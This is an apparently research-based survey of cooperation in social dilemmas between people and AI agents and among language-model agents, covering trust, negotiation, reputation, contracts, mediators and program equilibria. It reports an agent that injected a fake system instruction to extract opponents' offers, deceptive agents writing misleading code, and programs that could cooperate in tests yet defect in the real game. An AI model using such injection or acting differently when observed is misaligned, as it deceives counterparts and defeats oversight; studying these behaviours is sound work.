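People don't always cooperate as much with software as with other people. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with four well-known social dilemmas and a new game about reciprocity to compare how people play with human and AI partners. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with them, though only when cooperating less served their own interests. They reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents.

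These participants already trusted the agent and took advantage of it, so an AI agent that cooperates unconditionally with people may lack a protection that a generous human has. Distrust would have been easier for a developer to solve, because an agent can earn trust by cooperating reliably.

The effect is not universal. Deroy, one of that study's researchers, and others later repeated the comparison in the United States and Japan with two games. American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, but Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Unlike American participants, Japanese participants also had similar emotional responses to exploiting a cooperative human and a cooperative artificial agent. The lack of guilt about exploiting artificial agents therefore seems to depend on culture.

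*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment where 1,152 people interacted with language-model agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as they do with other people. These agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, as human participants did, but still established cooperation as a norm. This is evidence against pure benevolence as a way to win people's cooperation, though it doesn't show that breaking promises helps.

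Conversation may also narrow the difference between how much people cooperate with AI and with each other. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and chatted with it either before every round or only before the first round of each game. They cooperated often, and at first about as often as people who had played with each other in an earlier experiment.

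Just knowing that a program makes the decisions can still reduce cooperation. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on experiments in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure, they behaved normally, and many secretly let an AI decide for them as well.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for δ predicted people's cooperation better when the algorithm maximised profit than when it imitated humans. Thresholds such as the δ of 1/2 for tit-for-tat may therefore predict people's cooperation with profit-seeking agents better than their cooperation with each other.

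### Populations of models compared with people

If language models responded to one another as people do, researchers could apply human findings to them directly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by repeating a large prisoner's dilemma experiment, first run with people, using model agents.

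One version placed 625 players on a grid where each had four neighbours. In every round, a player chose one move to play against all four. It earned 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. The researchers tried nine open models and, for the main comparison, chose the version of Llama 4 whose average was closest to the human average.

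The model's cooperation followed roughly the same course as people's, falling early and then levelling off. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, both people and models cooperated about as much as they did on the grid. Some of the agreement between people and models comes from picking the best of nine. The levels still differed, with people cooperating in 37% of their moves on the grid and the model agents in 29%.

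Cooperation rates varied more among people on the grid than among the model agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. If every agent had the same 29% chance of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, luck alone would produce a spread of about 6 points, so in a game of that length the agents might hardly have differed in their tendency to cooperate. Qwen3-32B also produced a narrower spread than people did, and varying the randomness of the models' output did not widen it.

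The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate given its own last move and the share of its neighbours that had cooperated. For players on the grid that had just cooperated, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by 39 percentage points on average. For players that had just defected, the model's probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose their moves at random reduced the error after cooperation to 25 points.

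The same total cooperation in two populations is therefore poor evidence that an intervention will affect both in the same way. Adding a member who always contributes, for example, helps only if the others respond to more cooperation by cooperating more. If one population responds that way and the other responds by cooperating less, the addition would have opposite effects on them, even if their average cooperation was the same beforehand.

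### Warmth in negotiations between agents

Negotiation is a less artificial test of whether human findings apply when both sides are AI agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The 253 participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. In the rental and job cases, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

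The researchers had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warmer agents left a better impression and reached more deals. In the negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, so their overall advantage came from reaching deals more often.

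A press release from GlobeNewswire (2026) about the published version, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, describes one of the ruthless agents, whose prompt told it that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it also had trouble claiming value for itself. Those agents cooperated only if they were treated acceptably. If they had accepted any offer, the ruthless agent would presumably have done much better.

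Warmth isn't the same as unconditional cooperation. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal, and it did well at both. The result supports being pleasant to deal with, but is little evidence for making concessions. It is also only a correlation. Participants wrote their own prompts, and warmer prompts may have differed from colder ones in other ways, such as how carefully participants had prepared them.

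### Separating the game from the players

In most of the human results, one part follows from the rules of the game and another depends on who is playing. The first part applies to AI agents without further testing, as long as the rules are the same.

| Result | What follows from the game | What depends on the players |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions decline | They shrink if everyone gives a fixed fraction of what the others just gave | Whether players give less than their partners did |
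| A constant giver raises contributions | With a return of 0.4, the giver itself gains if the others match more than 75% | How closely the others match |
| Punishment sustains contributions | A fine above 0.6 tokens for each token withheld makes free-riding unprofitable | Whether anyone will punish at a loss |
| People exploit friendly programs | Against an unconditional cooperator, defecting always earns more | Whether guilt holds a player back |
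| Ruthless negotiators lose deals | Walking away is worthwhile if the alternative is better than the offer | Whether partners recognise this and leave |

AI agents' behavior can differ greatly between models. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, Gemini players kept contributing their fair share instead of giving less than their partners, so their contributions did not decline. Qwen players contributed more with free-riders than with fair partners, so a player who always contributes would be counterproductive in a group of them.

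### Causes of human cooperation and their counterparts

Guilt discourages people from exploiting cooperators, and anger makes them punish defectors even when they gain nothing by it. An agent that only maximises points has neither motive. GPT-4 refused to forgive a single defection, much like a person with a grudge, but a remark in the prompt was enough to change that. Agents may also punish defectors, though not necessarily well, as the losses of the high-effort o3-mini groups showed. Developers can build in a retaliation rule with a chosen strength and duration instead of relying on a model to have learned to punish usefully.

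Reputation affects people partly through pride and shame and partly through future payoffs. The second mechanism also applies to AI agents, because an agent with a good record gets better partners whether or not it cares what they think. But this mechanism requires lasting identities, which software agents, unlike people, don't have by nature.

Kinship seems at first to have an exact counterpart among AI agents, because two copies of a model are more alike than any two siblings. Biologists explain help between relatives by the genes they share. A gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. For agents, the policy takes the place of the gene. Suppose an agent meets a copy with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, always cooperating then earns 2r − 1 points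 more per round than always defecting, so it spreads if r is above one half. A company whose agents deal mostly with each other could meet this condition.

Copies of a model don't automatically have the same goals. Every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition ran on the same model, but they bargained against each other because their prompts gave them opposing sides to represent. Selection could favour help between copies only if someone rewarded the model for its copies' combined earnings.

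AI agents have a partial counterpart to human norms. Models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of ideas about fair shares and keeping promises, and a prompt can lead them to use these ideas, as the equal-split hint did for Qwen in Huynh and colleagues' games. An agent can also pass a norm on to others, as the trained cooperator in Hsing and colleagues' study did through conversation. Steady contributions seem to have signaled a norm to Weber and Murnighan's participants, but it is less clear that contributions alone would do this for models, given the opposite responses in the network experiment.

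Fatigue plays little part in the decline of human contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter reproduced the decline in simulations whose players never tired, and they cite an experiment in which cooperation resumed after a restart, which would be unlikely if the participants were tired. Fatigue matters more for preparation and monitoring. The agent that won the negotiation competition analysed its goals and limits before each of nearly 400 negotiations, which people could not realistically do, according to GlobeNewswire. Conditional cooperators have to keep checking how their partners behave, and AI agents can do this without tiring.

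Memory is part of human psychology, but designers choose what an AI agent remembers, and that choice determines how forgiving the agent can be. Participants in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment formed their expectations gradually, giving a weight of about 0.57 to what they had expected in the previous round and 0.42 to what others had given. When others gave less than expected, participants therefore lowered their expectations by less than half of the difference. The agents in the network experiment saw only the previous round, so they couldn't weigh a bad round against earlier ones. An agent with a complete record could hold a defection against its partner a thousand rounds later.

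### What is different about AI agents

Human groups mix people who always contribute with people who don't. In the first set of games that Weber and Murnighan analysed, about 9% of participants contributed in every round. If such people were spread at random, about 30% of groups of four would include at least one. In a population of identical agents, either all of them always contribute or none do. One model's behaviour can therefore determine how every group does, whereas a human population would produce a range of results.

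Identical agents may also make the same mistake together. Suppose each of six agents has a 5% chance of missing a payment. If their mistakes are independent, a group that needs every payment fails 26% of the time, while one that can tolerate two missed payments fails only 0.2% of the time. If all six always miss together, both groups fail 5% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore make failure less likely in a group with no margin for error, but they make a safety margin almost useless. The Qwen players' shared habit of skipping the last payment was an extreme case of this.

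Simultaneous mistakes also change which strategies recover cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players accidentally defect in the same round, they keep defecting until another mistake occurs. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift would each earn 1 point, switch, and cooperate again in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore has an advantage among copies of an AI agent that tend to err together, which experiments with people would be unlikely to reveal.

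Prompts can change an agent's policy much faster than experience seems to change people's. When Fischbacher and colleagues asked their participants to fill in the table again after the experiment, the answers were almost identical. In the later experiment, completing the tables before or after ten rounds of play made no significant difference. By contrast, telling Claude and Gemini to care only about their own payoff almost eliminated their payments at zero risk. Measuring a person's willingness to cooperate therefore helps predict how they will play their next game, but the same measurement of an agent may be outdated once its instructions are edited.

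In the negotiation competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to final and assuring them that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. It used what they revealed to claim more value. An agent that cooperates only under certain conditions is exposed to the same trick, since a partner that learns its conditions can do the minimum needed to meet them. A partner may even be able to rewrite those conditions, in which case it wouldn't need to meet the original ones.

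Finally, developers and users choose which agents exist. Changes to a model's training can alter how a whole population cooperates. In the network experiment, Llama models modified to weaken their safety training cooperated at different levels from the originals. Users may also select agents for success, as contestants in the negotiation competition did when they tested prompts against other agents, kept revising them and submitted the ones they thought would win. Nobody selects the participants in a public goods experiment for how much they earn, so the human shares of free-riders and conditional cooperators are no guide to the mix of agents that selection for success would produce.

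## Reputation, contracts and readable code as grounds for cooperation

Two agents that meet only once have no earlier moves to reciprocate, and data on people are of little help in predicting what an unfamiliar AI agent will do. An agent can still make its cooperation depend on how its partner has treated others, on a binding arrangement both have joined, or on the program its partner runs. In theory, any of these can make cooperation a best response even for an agent that cares only about its own points.

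### Good standing among strangers

Suppose players change partners every round, cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, so players again do at least as well by cooperating if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The only difference is that strangers now carry out the punishment.

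The hard part is deciding who is in good standing. Suppose players refuse to help anyone with a defection on record. If B refuses to help a known defector, that refusal goes on B's record as a defection. C then refuses to help B, D refuses to help C, and the number of players with a bad record can double every round.

Under a better rule, a player who defects against someone in bad standing doesn't lose standing for it. But to apply this rule, C has to know the record of the player B defected against, and perhaps the records of that player's partners too. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a strict version, in which players never regain lost standing, can sustain full cooperation if players see all these records and δ is high enough.

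### A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player that delegates alone. Each player can delegate or make its own move, and player A gets the following points for each combination of choices.

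| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates by itself | B defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whatever B does, delegating earns A at least as much as the alternatives, and it earns more than defecting if B delegates too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by delegating if B defects without delegating.

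In the three-player public goods game, the mediator has to withhold all contributions if one player stays out. If it contributed for the other two, the outsider would get 2 points instead of the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation, so everyone would rather be the outsider. But withholding all contributions means that a single player that fails to delegate, perhaps by mistake, reduces everyone's payoff from 1.5 points to 1.

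### A contract with payments

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5 points. A lone defector then gets 1.5 points instead of 3, and its partner gets 1.5 instead of 0. If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1 point.

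The payment only moves points between the players, and it works because both have agreed to it. Tewolde and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie's result that promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player makes them on its own.

### Six models, four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared these devices with ordinary repetition in their benchmark, CoopEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning played in every combination. The prompts gave the models a selfish goal, so the benchmark tests whether a device makes cooperation attractive to a selfish player.

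Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller does best by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both prices down to 2. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but if the investor cooperates and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

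Repetition and reputation used δ = 0.8 and showed players the last three rounds. The shorter version of reputation showed only the partner's own recent interactions, while the longer version added those of its past partners, their past partners and so on. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a mediator or a contract and then voted for any proposals it approved of. The players then decided whether to use the winning one.

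The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models. The researchers could not calculate it for reputation because a model's payoff there depends on the whole pool of players, not on a single match.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
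|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Much of the lead that contracts have comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did almost as well as contracts and mediation, and in the trust game it did better than both. Mediation probably did poorly in the public goods game because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and a mediator that needs every player to take part fails more easily with three players than with two. For example, if each player independently delegates 80% of the time, everyone delegates in 64% of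 pairs but only 51% of groups of three.

Without a device, selection removed GPT-4o, the model that cooperated most. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated unreliably earned less and became rare, so the remaining ones almost always cooperated. The set of six models was fixed, so no new strategy could enter that might have learned to exploit the survivors.

A high average can still leave some players badly off. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points everyone gets from full cooperation. Both figures are very uncertain because each combination of models played only three times. But a contract can transfer points between players in any direction, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

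### Why reputation did poorly

Reputation should in theory have worked in these experiments, since Tewolde and colleagues show that δ = 0.8 and three rounds of history are enough to support full cooperation in all four games. But they found that the longer record produced less cooperation than the shorter one, even though in theory it helps by showing whether a defection was justified. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when players saw fewer past rounds and when δ was lower, although a lower δ makes a good reputation less valuable.

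The models punished defection but failed to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, and they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history yet. Another model, used to judge their written reasoning, identified uncertainty about the others' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation and no reciprocity among the reasons given.

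In their first moves, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. A player that meets a new partner each round then sees mostly bad records, however it plays. The two Gemini versions had the lowest average scores under both forms of reputation, which suggests that cooperating at first with strangers didn't help a model's score in this population.

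The theory shows only that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each device, so it can't be used to rank them. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The observed order probably reflects how much a player has to assume about others. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is best whatever the others do. The models' proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, a player has to expect its partner to reciprocate, but it can soon find out whether the partner does. With reputation, it has to expect strangers to look up its record, interpret it correctly and act on it. Under mediation or contracts, one well-designed proposal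 was enough for a whole group, but for reputation to work, most players have to understand the rule.

### Commitments in realistic stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar devices in 1,535 stories about AI risks, each structured as one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, two copies of a model both cooperated 47% of the time, averaged over 15 models. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time, which is closer to CoopEval's result without a device.

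The researchers then added a description of a device, such as a contract or a mediator, to the stories and tested six models. Without a device, the models chose the action that was best for the two players together 62% of the time. Binding contracts raised this by 3 percentage points, a mediator raised it by 31, and contracts with penalties for breaking the agreement raised it by an amount between the two.

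This mediator privately recommended a move, and the players were free to ignore it. Such advice can't solve a prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, because defecting stays dominant. It can help in other games in the benchmark, where the players mainly need to choose the same option. The models may have taken the recommendation as a hint about how they were expected to play, so the 31 points don't show that advice would restrain a model with a firmly selfish goal.

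Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. A partner committed to swerving whatever happens is an unconditional cooperator, but if two copies of a model each count on the other to swerve, they will crash. An agreement therefore has to bind both the model reading it and its partner.

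### Programs that read each other

Cooperation can also rest on the partner's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's code and then chooses a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. His example was a program that cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

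CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies earn 2 points each in a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. But CliqueBot defects even against a copy with one renamed variable, so it would not help two developers who write cooperative programs independently.

### A program that simulates its partner

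Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that can cooperate with a partner whose code differs from its own. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's move.

When two copies of the program, A and B, play each other, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Each program in this chain has probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation. If ε = 0.05, the chain ends after 20 programs on average, and if ε were 0, it would never end. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

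Now suppose the partner submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p when it meets this one. The simulated partner also cooperates with probability p, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The partner loses 1 point when it cooperates and gains 2 when Oesterheld's program does, so its average score is

1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The partner's expected score rises with p as long as ε is below one half, so the partner does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.05, a partner that always cooperates earns 2 points and one that always defects earns 1.1. Against a partner that always defects, Oesterheld's program earns 0.95, only 0.05 less than it would by always defecting.

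The simulation takes the place of the next round in a repeated game. A partner that cooperates gets 2(1 − ε) points in return, just as it would get 2δ points for cooperating with tit-for-tat. The two players don't need to meet again, but each must be able to run the other's program.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about its partner without running the partner's code. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No partner can exploit it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

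If a program cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will, two copies of it cooperate with each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so by the theorem it can prove the statement, and both copies cooperate.

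Mihály Bárász and colleagues used this argument in 2014 for idealised programs that could search for proofs of any length. Andrew Critch and colleagues later showed that it also works for DupocBot when its limit on proof length is large enough.

CupodBot reverses the default and cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Surprisingly, two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two moves swapped. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so their moves must be opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the usual payoffs, it earns 3 points and CupodBot earns 0.

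DupocBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators because it can easily prove that they will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs with full access to each other's code, and every randomly initialized population became fully cooperative. In most of these populations, unconditional cooperators survived alongside DupocBot, which protected them by not cooperating with defectors. If the share of unconditional cooperators drifted upwards, defectors could return, as in a population of reciprocators. PrudentBot, from Bárász and colleagues' work, avoids this by also requiring proof that its partner would defect against a constant defector, so it defects against unconditional cooperators.

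### Similarity and partial information

Agents will often not know each other's full code. In similarity-based cooperation, which Oesterheld and colleagues proposed in 2023, each program receives only a number that measures how similar the two programs are. A program might cooperate if the number is high and defect if it is low.

Suppose two such programs cooperate, and A is then changed to always defect. If the measure misses the change with probability u, A gets 3 points with probability u and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2u. Cooperating gives A 2 points, so A gains nothing from the change if u is at most one half. The measure can therefore be quite crude, but it must detect differences that affect how the programs play. For example, two copies of the same language model look alike even if one has a prompt telling it to defect.

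Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs knew about each other, from nothing (0) to the partner's exact identity (1). Programs cooperated only if they were confident enough that their partner was one they would cooperate with. When they required 80% confidence and their information concerned the partner's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Requiring only 50% confidence lowered this threshold to 0.14, and requiring certainty raised it to 1. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs used, but more cautious programs needed more information before cooperation became possible.

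### Language models as readers of code

Proofs about anything as large as a language model are infeasible, but a language model can read a short program and judge what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models this way, as approximate interpreters of a partner's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse with strategies that involved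 chance.

Suppose a reader makes each kind of error 12% of the time. Submitting cooperative code instead of defecting code then raises the partner's chance of cooperating from 12% to 88%. This gains about 1.5 points for a sacrifice of 1, so the reader is accurate enough to reward cooperation if nobody writes code to mislead it. But a correct answer on the test doesn't tell the reader whether it could exploit the program, because tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperative partner.

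In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game against each other. They did this ten times, and saw their partner's previous program before each rewrite. Each program also received the partner's current code as input, so it could respond to it. Some copies had instructions to maximise their points, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

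The programs analysed the partner's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. The agents still kept adapting, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the partner's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit-for-tat. The agents did much of their code reading between games, then relied on reciprocity during them. This is sensible in a repeated game, but it leaves open whether the models would cooperate through code alone in a single round.

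Deceptive agents tried to exploit their partners most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code to mislead them, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents that simply aimed to maximise their points took over. All the agents were copies of one model, and each pairing had only ten runs.

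### Knowing which program runs

Everything so far assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

An agent can test a partner instead of reading its code, but a program can pass every test and still defect in situations nobody tested. Tests discourage defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Oesterheld's program also depends on this, because a partner that recognised a simulation could cooperate in it and defect in the real game.

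A language-model agent is especially hard to inspect because its behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt and the software around it, and a developer could publish one while changing another. The model can instead write a short program that plays on its behalf, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work, and its partner can read that program. Both sides would still need a host they trust to run the programs.

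Reputation needs a similar check, because it works only if agents keep the same identity. In CoopEval, the models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with those that had just cooperated, so even an agent with a good record would have gained by taking a new name.

### Who enforces a contract

In CoopEval, the software made every payment that a contract required. Outside an experiment, somebody has to establish who defected and collect the money. In the earlier example, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point and owes the cooperator 1.5 points. If the payment is collected with probability e, the defector's expected payment is 1.5e, which exceeds its gain only if e is above two thirds. If it owed 3 points instead, e would only need to be above one third.

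A contract can make up for weak enforcement by requiring a larger payment from a defector, but only if the defector has the money. Both agents could deposit the money with a third party before they play. That party has much the same power as a mediator, and both agents need a reason to believe that it will apply the terms as written. The agents also need a means of payment that is worth about as much to the receiver as to the payer, and agents that control neither money nor computing time may not have one.

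### Committing too early

Even with perfect enforcement, an agent can gain by committing first. Suppose A publishes a program that cooperates 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If B has not yet chosen its program, its best response is to always cooperate, which earns it 1.2 points instead of 1, while A earns 2.4. This is the extortion described earlier, carried out in a single round.

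B has the same incentive to publish such a program before A does. If both publish without waiting, neither meets the other's condition, and each earns 1 point instead of the 2 they would have earned on equal terms.

B could have a policy of refusing unequal terms. Refusing A's offer would reduce B's score by 0.2 points and A's by 1.4, so A would do better to offer equal terms if it knew of the policy in advance. A has to be able to see the policy before it commits to a program, because after that a refusal only lowers both scores.

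## Training agents to reciprocate

An agent also needs a policy for partners that have signed no contract and published no code. Developers often train such policies with reinforcement learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring more reward than usual. But when several agents in a social dilemma learn this way, each for its own reward, they usually end up defecting.

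### Why independent learners defect

Suppose agents A and B play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A cooperates with probability p after B cooperates and with probability q after B defects. For simplicity, B cooperates with probability b in every round, whatever A does.

When A learns, it changes p and q in whichever direction would raise its score if B's policy stayed the same. If b is 1/2, raising p by 0.1 makes A cooperate in another 5% of rounds and lose 0.05 points a round. Raising q by 0.1 has the same effect, so A lowers both. Each time B cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets 2(p − q) points back. If p and q start equal, B gets nothing back, so it lowers b, and both agents learn to defect.

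A would do better to keep p high and lower only q. Once p − q exceeded 1/2, B would get a higher payoff by cooperating and would learn to do so. But A would benefit only after B had learned to cooperate, and A's calculation treats B's policy as fixed. B's calculation treats A's policy the same way, so neither learner accounts for its influence on what the other learns.

Language models have the same problem. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models were not rewarded for harming the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with better results than mutual defection gives, but drifted towards mutual defection during training. In one of the division games, the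 models told each other honestly which of them valued the coins more, then both asked for all the coins.

### Switching between two trained policies

One early remedy was to train agents' moves with reinforcement learning but write the rule for reciprocating by hand. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) did this for games where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. In their game Coins, two players collect coins of two colours on a small board. A player earns 1 point for each coin they take, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points.

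Agents trained to maximise their own points learned to take every coin, while agents trained to maximise the two players' total learned to take only coins of their own colour. The finished agent has both policies and starts with the cooperative one. When its partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the game with and without that move to estimate what the partner gained. Once these gains pass a threshold, the agent uses the selfish policy for just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. Then it cooperates again.

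The table shows average points per game of Coins.

| Agent | Score with its own kind | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switches, based on the partner's gains | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Defects forever after any unexpected move | 2 | 0 | −59 |

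The switching agent is the only one that gives its partner a reason to cooperate. It estimates gains instead of checking moves because two separately trained cooperators rarely play exactly alike, so an agent that treated every unexpected move as a defection would also defect against cooperators (last row).

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners. The learners exploited an unconditional cooperator but learned to cooperate with the switching agent, and both players then scored more. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore lead to cooperation if the partner already reciprocates, but it fails when neither player has learned to reciprocate yet.

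### Judging a partner by results

The switching agent has to see its partner's moves. For games where it can't, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed an agent that looks only at its own rewards. In the paper's game Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point. If an agent doesn't catch it, it swims to the other side and matures, and is then worth 3 points to the other agent.

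The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above a threshold T:

T = (1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when only the agent cooperates).

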